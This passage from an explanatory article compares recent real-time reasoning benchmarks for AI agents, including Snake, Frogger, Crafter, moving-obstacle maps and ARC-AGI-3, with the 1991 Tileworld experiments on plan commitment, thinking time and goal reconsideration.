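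Building the table can take too long as well. To keep up, the method must plan for the next 100 seconds of starting times within 100 seconds. It did so in 80.5 per cent of problems on the map of small rooms, but in only 36.1 per cent on the map with random walls and 34.5 per cent on the map with large rooms, where ordinary replanning hardly ever failed. The planner must also know every future movement of the obstacles, so it suits a railway with a timetable better than a Tileworld, where new holes open in unpredictable places.

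### The same settings as the Tileworld?

The new environments share some of the Tileworld's settings and leave out others.

| Environment | While the agent thinks | What the experimenters varied | What costs the agent points | What the agent can reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tileworld, 1991 | The world moves and the agent stands still | Rate of change, planning time, commitment | Time | Target and route together |
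| Real-Time Reasoning Gym | World and agent both move | Tokens per step, difficulty, design of the agent | Time | The next move, and in Snake the next apple |
| Frogger and Snake (Schneider and colleagues) | The world moves | Tokens per step, training | Time | The next move, and in some Snake tasks the next item |
| Crafter and network search | The world stops | How often the agent plans, training | Poor or unstable plans | The route, and in Crafter the immediate goal |
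| Maps with moving obstacles | The obstacles move | The map | Delay, which can make a plan useless | The route |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The world stops | Reasoning effort, setup | Extra actions | Its guess at the goal, and its moves |

The number of tokens per step corresponds to the 1990 setting for the relative speed of acting and thinking. It doesn't change dynamism, because an apple that lasts 20 steps gives the snake 20 moves regardless of the number of tokens per step. None of these experiments varied dynamism separately from thinking time, so they can't show whether an agent that thinks at a constant speed should become more or less committed to its plan as its world speeds up, which was the main question in 1991 and 1994.

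In the moving games, time passes while a model writes tokens but not while it reads them, so a new observation takes no game time. Kinny and Georgeff's agents could likewise watch their target without effort. This favours the model that receives observations mid-reasoning, since a real robot needs time to process a camera image. The score also excludes computing costs, so the combined agent is not penalised for using a second model.

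Few of the environments give the agent a reason to reconsider its goal. In Freeway, in Frogger and on the maps, the agent has one destination and chooses only how and when to get there, so it replans without reconsidering its goal. In Snake, the agent can choose between apples, but they are all worth the same, and when it changes course it may be heading for another apple or just avoiding a wall. Crafter comes closest to the robot with two requests. In one game, the trained agent stopped what it was doing to look for food when its health was low, which changed its goal and not just its route. But Crafter pauses while the agent decides, so it can't show whether the agent would have done better to carry on than to stop and think.
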